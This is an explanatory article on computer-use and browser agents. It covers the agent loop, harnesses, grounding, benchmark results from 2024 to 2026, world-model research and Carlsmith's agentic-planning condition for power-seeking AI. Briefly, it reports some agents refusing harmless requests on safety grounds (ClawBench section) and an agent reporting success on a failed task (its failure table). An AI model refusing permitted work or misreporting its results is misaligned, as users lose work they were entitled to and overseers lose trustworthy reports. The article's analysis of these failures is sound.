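# Computer-use and browser agents: the gap between forming plans and executing them

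## Computer-use agents and the meaning of agentic planning

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with surrounding software, that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent does the same, but only inside a web browser. Both work through graphical interfaces designed for people, so in principle they can use any software a person can, including old programs that have no other interface. Typical jobs are filling out forms, testing applications and moving information between programs.

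Since 2024, computer-use agents have often stated a sensible series of steps and then clicked the wrong thing, lost track of what had changed, or not noticed that a step had failed. They now finish most short desktop tasks (Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at 86% on a standard test). The weakness still matters beyond engineering, because a well-known argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that make plans and carry them out. It is not obvious whether the argument covers a system that plans well but acts badly, and the answer depends partly on how the system gets from a plan to an action.

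### One pass through the loop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on their account at an online shop to 14 Mill Lane and leave the billing address alone. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot of the shop's home page. It produces some reasoning and a next step, perhaps "open the account menu at the top right". The agent must then turn that step into a definite target, such as the point 1,190 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 42 from the top. Matching a described step to an exact element or screen position is called grounding. The surrounding software clicks at that point, the page changes, and the model receives a new screenshot along with a record of what came before. In later passes, the agent opens the list of addresses, types the new street and presses Save. The loop ends when the model replies in words without requesting another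 action, or when it reaches the developer's step limit.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here *g* is the user's goal, *o* is what the agent observes at step *t*, *m* is the context or memory it has kept, and *a* is its action. π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns those three inputs into an action. The "~" means that the agent draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different clicks on different runs.

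The formula has no term for a plan or for grounding. Most agents do both, and also check whether an action had its intended effect. Bai and colleagues point out that some systems merge all these stages in a single model, while others give each its own module. Planning and grounding therefore describe what an agent does, and may not correspond to separate components inside it.

The formula uses *o*, for observation, because the agent never sees the whole state. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on real desktop software, treats computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action moves the environment from one state to the next. The shop's state includes the address in the company's database, while the screen may show a form with the new address that the agent has not yet saved.

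### What an agent sees and what it can do

Screenshots are the most general kind of observation, since every graphical program produces a picture. A browser agent can also read the document object model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements that the browser builds from the page's code. The DOM contains every heading, link, button and text box, but it is very long. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page with 423 elements, which came to 186,490 tokens (the small units in which a model takes in text or images) as code and 1,445 as a picture.

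The accessibility tree is a more compact description, which browsers and operating systems maintain for aids such as screen readers. It gives each element's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy, and, as *OSWorld-Human* (2025) notes, it can include elements that are not visible on screen. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, each line of the tree names an element and gives it a reference, so a button called "Search" might have the reference "ref_4". The model can then click by giving the reference instead of finding the button in a picture, which makes grounding much easier. References expire when the page changes substantially. The tree also often has no useful entry for graphics that a program draws directly, for embedded video or for a remote desktop, so the model has to fall back on screenshots and coordinates. A compromise called Set-of-Marks overlays numbered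 labels on the clickable parts of a screenshot, and the model picks a number.

The actions are mostly those available to a person using a computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* offers its models 17 actions, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing keys, waiting, taking a screenshot and zooming in on part of one. Xie and colleagues added signals with which the agent declares a task finished or impossible, so an agent can also make mistakes about when to stop. For web pages, Zheng and colleagues divide an action into an element, an operation and a value. In the address task, one action would be the street field, "type", and "14 Mill Lane". A model usually describes all three in a sentence. Simple text processing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well, but finding the element is hard.

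Some agents also run code. OpenAI recommends that developers let its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the interface, because one program can combine several actions with loops and conditions. This blurs the line between planning and execution. For example, a script that fills in the address form and presses Save only if the postcode field is not empty is both a small plan and the means of carrying it out.

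### The harness

The model controls the computer only through software called the harness, which gives it observations and a set of possible actions, translates its requests into mouse and keyboard events, and stores its notes. Much of this work is routine, but it can still cause an agent to fail.

For example, harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them, because models accept images only up to a certain size. If the real screen measures 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and the screenshot 1,280 by 720, the harness must double the model's coordinates, turning a click at (1190, 42) into one at (2380, 84). Without this step, the click will land near the middle of the screen's top edge every time, and anyone reading the log could conclude that the model chose the wrong coordinates. Anthropic lists missing scaling as the likely cause when clicks are consistently off in one direction.

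The harness also manages memory. A screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), so a model with a 200,000-token context window runs out of room in well under 100 screenshots. Harnesses make room by dropping old screenshots or replacing the history with a summary. Simple dropping can lose the original instructions and the record of what the agent has already tried. Anthropic therefore recommends a summary that preserves the user's instructions word for word, along with errors, progress, the current state and the next step. In the address task, a careless summary could easily omit the instruction to "leave the billing address alone".

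The harness also reports when an action fails to run. A model can send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. If one fails, the harness skips the rest and reports which one failed, and the model makes a new plan on its next turn. But if the model mistakenly clicks Cancel instead of Save, the click still runs, and the harness may return only "OK". The model can catch the mistake only by looking at the next screen, and Anthropic warns that its models sometimes assume an action succeeded without checking.

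### Two senses of "execution"

Here, a plan means the steps an agent intends to take towards a goal, and their order, whether or not the agent writes them down. "Execution" is more ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means choosing and performing the individual click or keystroke that a step requires. Most of that work is grounding, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUA-Skill* that on a desktop the agent must repeat it after every change of state.

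In the broad sense, execution means everything after the agent states its first plan, which adds three jobs. State tracking is keeping an accurate record of the current state of the environment and the task, including what the screen does not show. It becomes demanding in long tasks like those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents must carry information across applications and earlier records while the environment changes. Verification is checking whether an action, or the whole task, had the intended result. Replanning is changing the remaining steps after an action fails or the situation changes.

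None of these three is much like a motor skill. Suppose pressing Save opens a box asking whether to use the new address for billing as well. To answer "No", an agent has to remember the instruction and apply it to a question that its first plan did not cover. An agent also benefits from a world model, meaning whatever inside it lets it predict how the environment will respond to an action. An agent that expects a confirmation message after pressing Save can notice if none appears.

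So "it plans well but executes badly" can describe two different agents. One chooses the right action at each step but keeps missing the button, while the other starts with a good plan but doesn't work out what to do as the task proceeds. The table gives one possible failure of the address task for each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Possible failure in the address task | Kind of failure |
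| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The list of countries opens in a system menu that the screenshot does not capture | Execution, broad sense only |
| Planning | The agent sets out to change the address on one past order, and never considers the account settings | Planning |
| Grounding | The agent means the Edit button for the delivery address and picks the one for billing | Execution, both senses |
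| Action | The agent types the new street after the old one without clearing the field | Execution, both senses |
| State tracking | The agent leaves the form to look up a postcode and later treats the unsaved address as saved | Execution, broad sense only |
| Verification | The shop rejects the postcode in small red type, and the agent reports success | Execution, broad sense only |
| Replanning | The agent sees the rejection and presses Save again, several times | Execution, broad sense only |

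Telling these apart after the fact can be hard. A trajectory, the full record of a run's observations, reasoning and actions, may show a click on the wrong Edit button without showing whether the model chose that button or chose the right one and missed. *Tactile* (2026) describes a harness that treats observing, grounding, acting and verifying as separate decisions, which agents working from screenshots often combine, and that records the model's chosen candidate separately from the click. Another approach is the oracle experiment, in which people or a program supply one part of the agent's job correctly so researchers can see how well the rest works. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had people identify the element that the model's description referred to.

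The agent's own verification is also distinct from the tester's. *cua-speedrun* (2026) defines a task as an environment, its starting state, an instruction and a verification function, which is part of the test. For the address task, the function might look up both addresses in the shop's database. An agent that entered the new delivery address but also overwrote the billing address would get no credit under strict completion, which counts a task only if every requirement is met, and some credit under partial completion, which gives credit for each requirement met. Both measures check the result because, as *Work Agents* (2026) argues, getting individual operations right is not enough if they do not add up to the outcome the user wanted.

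### Carlsmith's condition

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines an argument that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The argument concerns systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

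Power is useful for a great many goals, so a system that chooses its actions by their expected effects may have reason to seek power whatever its goal is. The argument needs agentic planning because this reasoning does not apply to a system that chooses its actions in some other way.

By agentic planning, Carlsmith means that a system "makes and executes plans" to achieve its objectives, and that it relies on models of the world to do so. The central examples are people planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In Carlsmith's analysis, the system has a model of how its actions cause outcomes, and it uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which are its objectives.

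Carlsmith means this loosely. The system has to do something close enough to those two things to justify predicting its behaviour on that basis, but it can use any algorithm or form of representation. It does not have to plan in all circumstances, or have simple, long-term or constant objectives. A system that plans only when someone gives it a task still counts as a planner, and computer-use agents usually work this way. The system can also consist of many interacting parts that are not planners themselves, so one model can do the reasoning and another the clicking.

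The examples suggest a fairly low bar for agentic planning. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. So does the Go program AlphaGo, although it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Thermostats and robots that twitch at random do not qualify.

Carlsmith also excludes systems that merely generate plans, such as a language model prompted to write an excellent business plan, because they do not produce the plan in order to select actions that promote their own objectives. A computer-use agent appears different, since the step it states guides its next click, and the resulting screen affects the next step.

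Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning includes the word "executes", and the human examples all end with somebody doing what they planned. But Carlsmith gives no success rate that a system must reach, so readers can take the requirement more or less strictly. An agent might intend to open the address list, edit the delivery address, save it and check the result, but then overwrite the billing address and report success. The definition doesn't settle whether such an agent lacks agentic planning or has it and lacks something else.

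## How often agents finish whole tasks, 2024 to 2026

Carlsmith doesn't specify how reliably an agent must execute plans, but it still matters whether agents fail one task in ten or nine in ten. The best agents failed almost nine in ten short desktop tasks in April 2024 and about one in seven in August 2026. Even the best agents usually get something wrong on jobs that take a person more than an hour. Results on live websites depend heavily on which sites and tasks the testers chose.

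### Short desktop tasks

The standard test is OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues published in April 2024. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs on an Ubuntu computer, including a browser, an email client, an image editor and an office suite. Before each task, the test software prepares a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset), copies the necessary files onto it and opens the right windows.

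When the agent stops, a script written for the task checks the final state of the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any remain in the browser. In 30 of the tasks, the user wants something the software cannot do, and the agent passes only by recognising this. Checking the final state is fairer than comparing the agent's clicks with a reference solution, because it accepts any route to the right result. But it gives no credit for a good plan alone, and a failing score doesn't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

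The best agent in the original paper completed 12.24% of the tasks. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the accessibility tree as text and no screenshots. No model given only screenshots completed more than 6%. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The difference was largest on tasks that involved several applications, where the students did as well as on other tasks but every agent completed less than 8%.

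Developers now report scores on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test. Yutori, which makes browser agents, publishes a copy of the official results from July 2025 onwards. The table shows some of the successive record scores among models that worked only through the screen, without an accessibility tree or the ability to run code.

| Date of entry | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
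| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

The company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in July 2026 with an agent that could also run code. Developers' own figures are close to the official ones. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Fable 5, from Anthropic's system card, and 78.7% for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's launch materials.

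Part of the rise since 2024 comes from higher step limits. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps, while most recent entries allow 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks in 15 steps, 58.1% in 50 and 62.9% in 100. Even at 15 steps, this late-2025 model completed more than three times the share of tasks that the best agent of 2024 did, though the two sets of tasks differed somewhat.

Another pair of entries, both from July 2025, bears more directly on planning and execution. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks alone and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model specialised for grounding. Other parts of the harness may have changed too, so better clicking may not explain the whole difference. Still, o3 seems to have produced workable plans for many tasks that it could not carry out by itself.

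Agents have also overtaken the students' 72.36%. A system that made ten attempts at each task and selected one passed it narrowly in December 2025, and models working only through the screen passed it the following April. This milestone is weaker than it sounds, because the students took the original test, not the repaired one, and someone who uses a spreadsheet program every day would presumably beat a student who has never opened it. Most of the agents' scores also come from a single run. With about 370 tasks, chance could move a score of 86% by three or four points either way, so Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4%, may be due to chance.

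### Jobs that take an hour or more

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of about 1.6 hours. One is filling out a student visa application, which a single wrong field may make useless. Agents therefore score much lower on strict completion than on partial completion.

The two best-known recent results date from the same week. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, lists computer use among the areas where the model improved most. Steel's leaderboard, which collects published results and notes how each developer obtained them, gives the model 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict completion. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later and promoted its ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a partial score of 72.6%.

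The leading scores come from different set-ups, so they don't establish that Fable 5.1 is five points ahead. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for its run, as OpenAI notes in a footnote. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection and reported its highest score across effort settings.

| Model | Partial | Strict | Set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
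| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline tasks only; best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – | Offline tasks only; the benchmark's authors ran it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Offline tasks only; best of three runs in Google's harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, ran it |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |

Anthropic measured a partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 70.2% on the offline tasks and 68.3% in Snorkel's run, so leaving out the online tasks probably doesn't raise scores much. This doesn't help in judging Fable 5.1, because changes to the grading could affect scores more than the choice of tasks. If Anthropic's changes corrected real faults, its figure may be more accurate, but it is still a score on a different test.

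Step limits also affect scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives the company's own agent, Navigator n2, a partial score of 45.5% with 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500. An agent that sends several actions at once can get more done within the same limit.

The difference between partial and strict scores also contains some information about how agents fail. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. If Fable 5.1 had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 0.779, it would have completed a typical task with a probability of

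$$0.779^{27} \approx 0.001$$

or about once in a thousand attempts. It actually completed 41.7% of the tasks, so its errors must cluster in some tasks and leave others untouched. Assuming that the partial score is an average over tasks, one can also work out how much credit the model earned on the tasks it did not complete:

$$\frac{77.9 - 41.7}{100 - 41.7} \approx 0.62$$

On average, then, it met about 62% of the requirements of a task that it failed. This could result from an agent understanding the job but making mistakes while doing it, or from its plan leaving out some of the requirements.

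Progress has been fast on this test as well. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% strict completion in the benchmark's own evaluation, and Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5 have since exceeded 31% without Anthropic's modifications. In OpenAI's simulations, time per task also fell, from 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 40 for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in reasoning and vision in a later release, so these scores probably understate what the newest agents can do.

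### Live websites

Desktop benchmarks mostly use software and websites that the testers control. A live shopping site, by contrast, may redesign its checkout overnight, require a login, or cover the page with a pop-up. Many sites also try to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and found that website changes had made 47% of them unworkable or left their recorded solutions out of date. They then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They left out sites with strong bot protection, so the scores only cover sites that are relatively open to agents.

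At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed between 28% and 31%. These results were a shock because developers had been reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, another test on live sites. Xue and colleagues showed that WebVoyager was easy by building a crude agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

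Agents failed much more often on longer tasks. Operator succeeded on 83.1% of tasks that a person could do in five steps or fewer. Across all six agents, the average success rate dropped by 31.6 percentage points on tasks of six to ten steps, and by another 15.4 points on longer ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, and it often missed a number or date in the instructions. Pop-ups and repeated actions lengthened failed runs. For Operator and two other agents, failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

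Later scores on Online-Mind2Web are not obviously better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks, reported 22 evaluations in October 2025. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct, the harness that Zheng and colleagues had built in early 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.0% in a different harness, at a total cost of $1,577, compared with $171 for GPT-5. These models were unlikely to be worse at using websites than the older model behind Operator. The harness and grading method probably account for much of the difference. These scores are also now more than a year old.

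*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a harder test of everyday errands, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. It gave eight models 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. Most earlier tests on live sites only required agents to find information, because testing purchases would have meant placing real orders. In ClawBench, everything proceeds normally until the agent submits the final request, which the test software captures and blocks. A model then compares the agent's run and the captured request with those of a person who completed the same task.

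Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, Zhipu's GLM-5 completed 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. All the models failed the same 68 tasks, although a person had completed every one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the runs, which could have biased the results in its favor, but human reviewers passed slightly more of its runs (34.6%) than it did.

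A month earlier, the same model had completed 72.1% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. On ClawBench, its successful runs used a median of 64 browser actions and its failed runs 120, so most failures did not come from giving up too soon. In failed runs, the model kept retrying until it hit anti-bot walls, inspected the same page again or repeatedly tried to submit. A run could also count as a failure when a CAPTCHA stopped the agent, even if the agent had done everything else correctly.

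Other models failed for different reasons. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions per task and ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, while GLM-5 ran into the 30-minute time limit 69 times. Some models refused harmless requests on safety grounds. Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation step and did not submit. In the address task, this would mean filling in the new address correctly but not pressing Save. Such an agent may be confused about whether it has finished, or it may be reluctant to take an irreversible step without permission. Many users would want that reluctance when money is involved, so it seems wrong to treat all of ClawBench's failures as a lack of skill.

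Newer models do much better on at least one live test. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80.0% of 100 web tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The tasks include form filling, PDFs and pages that change as the agent uses them. Browser Use designed the test and sells tools for browser agents. The run cost $580.87, or nearly $6 a task.

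### Is computer use solved?

The main argument that computer use is essentially solved is that several agents now score above 80% on OSWorld-Verified, where the human baseline is 72%. The BU Bench result suggests that this ability carries over to live sites. Speed also supports the argument, since GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, less than half the median time that people need. OpenAI comes close to this view when it says that the model can take on many time-consuming tasks "faster than you can", but it supports that remark with times from demonstration runs, which show how quickly the model can work when it succeeds but not how often it succeeds.

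Sceptics can point to strict completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 and to the ClawBench paper, which describes current agents as "far from reliable real-world online assistants". They can also note that in early 2025, scores near 90% on WebVoyager made browsing look almost solved, until the best agent scored 61% on a better selection of tasks. Scores also fell when testers moved from the short tasks of OSWorld to the long ones of OSWorld 2.0.

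The sceptics are right about long tasks. Even on the most favourable figure, Fable 5.1 left at least one requirement unmet in 58% of them, and somebody would have to find and fix the error. A partial score of 78% is little help to someone whose visa application contains a mistake. The optimists have the stronger case on short desktop tasks, where some of the remaining failures may reflect faulty tests.

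Agents' success rate on the live web is harder to estimate. All eight models in the ClawBench paper predate Fable 5, which appeared in June 2026, and strict completion on long desktop tasks has risen by at least half since Claude Opus 4.8. The 33% success rate therefore probably understates how often today's agents succeed. BU Bench may overstate their success, because its maker has a commercial interest in the result. We would learn more from running the newest models on ClawBench than from another point or two on OSWorld-Verified, especially if the testers counted CAPTCHAs and refusals separately from mistakes.

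## Forming a plan and predicting what an action will do

An agent may fail a task because it never had a workable plan. Carlsmith's condition also requires plans to rest on models of the world, so a computer-use agent needs some idea of what a click will do before making it. In experiments since 2024, better plans have helped agents a great deal, especially when a model revises them during the task, while explicit predictions of the next screen have helped much less.

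### Where a plan comes from

The simplest agents decide only the next step on each pass through the loop. In the address task, the model might open the account menu because shops usually keep addresses there, and consider the billing address only when it appears on screen. Such an agent may still have a plan, since it can intend later steps without writing them down. It also adapts easily to surprises. But one model has to handle both the strategy and the details of the page, and *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that models doing both often lose track of the goal.

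Alternatively, the model can write out all the steps first and then follow them. This keeps the goal in view and gives people something to check. But the model writes the plan before seeing most of the pages involved. It can write "open the most recent order", but it can't yet know which order that is. If a search returns nothing, the model may go on to the next step anyway.

In a planner-executor design, one model, the planner, breaks the request into subgoals, and a second, the executor, turns each subgoal into clicks and typing. In the full version of Plan-and-Act, the planner writes a new plan after every action.

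In one example from Erdogan and colleagues, the user asks for a shipping report covering 5 August 2022 to 1 March 2023. The planner receives the code of the shop's administration page and writes a five-step plan, which the executor carries out in seven actions.

| Planner's step | Executor's actions |
| --- | --- |
| Open the shipping report in the Reports section | Click "Reports"; click "Shipping" |
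| Enter the date range | Type the first date under "From"; type the second under "To" |
| Generate the report | Click "Show Report" |
| Make sure the details are visible | Scroll down |
| Finish with a message | State that the report now exists |

The executor chooses elements by their number in the page's code, so grounding is fairly easy here. It still has to work out that opening the report takes two clicks and that a date range goes in two separate fields.

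Replanning can repair a failed step but lose one of the user's requirements. In another example, the user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The executor searches a map site for "Library at CMU" and gets no results. The planner's new plan is to search for "Library near CMU", get directions to each result and report the closest. This lets the agent continue, but it changes the task, because the closest library near CMU may not belong to the university.

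New plans can also serve as the agent's memory. If the task is to follow a software project's top contributor, the first plan can't include that person's name. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can put the name into the remaining steps.

### How much better plans helped

Language models' training data contains few examples of web plans matched to the actions that carry them out, so Erdogan and colleagues used models to generate some. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote new requests, an existing web agent attempted them, and another model picked out the successful runs. GPT-4o then read each successful run and wrote a plan for it, noting which actions belonged to which step. Plans that a model writes without a run to work from often don't match how the sites work.

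The planner and executor were separately trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. A typical run provided eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner, so GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more plans modelled on the existing ones and another 5,000 for tasks like those the agent had failed in validation.

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites that include a shop, a forum, a map and a code-hosting service. The table shows how the strict completion rate changed as the planner improved, for an untrained executor and for the best-trained one.

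| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Plus plans from the new runs | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Plus a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| Plus written reasoning by both models | – | 57.6% |

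The untrained executor gives the clearest comparison, because only the planner changes. Its success rate was roughly three times as high with the planner that replanned after every action as with the untrained planner. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that poor plans may have limited performance more than poor execution did. Bad plans also did harm, since the trained executor did worse with an untrained planner than executors trained to work without a planner.

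This is good evidence that planning limited these agents, but some of the improvement came from other abilities. Better fixed plans added 15 percentage points for the untrained executor, and replanning added another 15. Although a model called the planner does the replanning, it is execution in the broad sense, because the model has to read the new page, work out what the last action achieved and decide what remains to be done.

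The planner also learned facts about particular websites, such as where the shop's software keeps its reports. Even a person who is good at planning might write a bad plan without knowing such facts. Training the executor raised the success rate by another 10 points even with the replanning planner, so execution was still a limit. The smaller improvements in the table are less certain, since the gain from written reasoning amounts to only six tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how much today's best agents would gain from a separate planner.

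### Simulating a click before making it

A chess program can try a move in memory and take it back, but an agent on a live website can't take back an order once it has submitted it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore had a language model imagine the results of actions before choosing one. Their system, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

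1. A model proposes several actions and discards those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a model describes in a sentence or two how the page would change.
3. A model scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores.
4. The agent performs the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

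Leaving out the first step, the rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

where *A* is the set of remaining actions, *o* is the current observation and "sim" is the model's description of what would follow. In the address task, the system might compare pressing Save with ticking a box marked "use for billing too". If it predicts that ticking the box would change the billing address, that action should get a low score before it does any damage.

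With GPT-4o in all the roles, WebDreamer completed 37% of a 100-task sample of Online-Mind2Web, compared with 26% for an agent that decided step by step. On VisualWebArena, which uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, it completed 23.6%, compared with 17.6% for the step-by-step agent. An agent that actually tried different paths and backtracked did slightly better, at 26.2%, but it took about four times as long as WebDreamer and couldn't safely explore this way on live sites.

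WebDreamer can also simulate a next action on the predicted page and continue from there. Looking two or three steps ahead helped less than looking one step ahead, because the model kept generating convenient buttons that the predicted page didn't contain. After a few such steps, every option appeared to lead to success.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested prediction more directly. They recorded people carrying out 100 requests on WebArena's websites. They then gave models a page, the action the person took and two candidates for the next page: the real one and a similar one from the same session. Four leading models at the time averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did much better than the models.

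The same models chose better when they were told what each action would do. Given ten possible actions, GPT-4o picked the right one 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it was also shown the page each action would produce. Some of its wrong choices therefore came from failing to predict outcomes.

Chae and colleagues concluded that language models had no world model, while WebDreamer's results suggested that they had a useful one. This may partly be because choosing an action requires less detail than telling two similar pages apart. The strength of the model also mattered. GPT-4o needed no special training to make predictions that helped WebDreamer, but predictions from the smaller GPT-4o-mini didn't help Chae and colleagues' agent. When they trained a small model on about 14,000 recorded actions, its predictions raised the agent's success rate on a 200-task sample from 18% to 22%.

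When Chae and colleagues examined 50 of the trained model's wrong predictions, 42% described things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a control worked. For example, the model predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had left the old text in the search box.

### What world models add now

These results are two years old, and researchers have since built specialised models that predict screens in much more detail. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes models that predict the next screen as a sketch, an image or web code that a browser can display. WebDreamer's basic procedure of proposing, predicting and scoring is still common, according to *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026).

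*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5 of 64 benchmarks for computer-use agents and robots explicitly tested whether a system could anticipate the effects of its actions. In one recent test, *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 28 model configurations had to put screens in order, infer actions and pick the true next screen. The best scored 60.4 on the benchmark's own scale, which isn't comparable with the percentages from 2024. Larger models and models specialised for interfaces did not reliably do better.

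Even a very good predictor will fail if the screen leaves out a fact that the result depends on. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes 800 pairs of situations in Android apps where the screen and the next action are identical but the results differ. For example, two phones may show the same empty note, but pressing Paste produces different text because their clipboards differ. Two world models that saw only the screen and the action never predicted both results in a pair correctly.

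That score of zero is weak evidence of the models' skill, because with the same information nobody could tell the two situations apart. The results with the full session history are more informative. The models got about half of the clipboard pairs right, but at most 14% in the other three categories. When another model first extracted the hidden fact from the history and stated it, the world models got about 80% of all pairs right. The information was in the history, but the world models mostly couldn't use it.

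The benefit for whole tasks was much smaller. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% alone, 58.6% with a world model (three more tasks) and 60.3% when the world model also received the hidden facts (another two).

The predictions also may not be what helps. A system that predicts outcomes and scores them might improve because it evaluates each action a second time. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two versions of a model to rank possible actions. Both learned from the same examples of correct actions, but only one also received a predicted next screen. They were measured on how often a correct action scored higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version without predictions scored about 0.95, and adding predictions changed the score by less than 0.001.

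Gu and colleagues had found that removing the simulation from WebDreamer eliminated most of the benefit. The results may differ because Gu and colleagues used a general-purpose model to score actions, while Tang and colleagues trained one to do it. Describing the outcome may help a general-purpose model judge an action, while the trained model has already learned which actions tend to work. The trained model may still contain a world model, since it may have learned the consequences of actions without ever writing down a prediction.

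Tang and colleagues' ranking model also did better than simulation on AndroidWorld. With a small Qwen model proposing the actions, the success rate was 23.9% when the agent took its first choice, about 28% with simulation and 35.3% with the ranking model. Simulation did better in one case, reaching 38.9% on MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks, with the same small model proposing actions, compared with 32.0% for the ranking model.

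Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, used an oracle experiment to rule out poor predictions as the reason for their agents' small gains. At each step, a model proposed three actions. The researchers saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out each action, took a real screenshot of the result and restored the machine. A judge then used the screenshots to choose an action.

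They ran this on 360 OSWorld tasks, with and without a tutorial for each task. Some tutorials came from the web, and a Gemini model wrote the others. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Information available to the agent | 15-step limit | 50-step limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra information | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| Real screenshots two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Tutorial | 51.7% | 57.4% |
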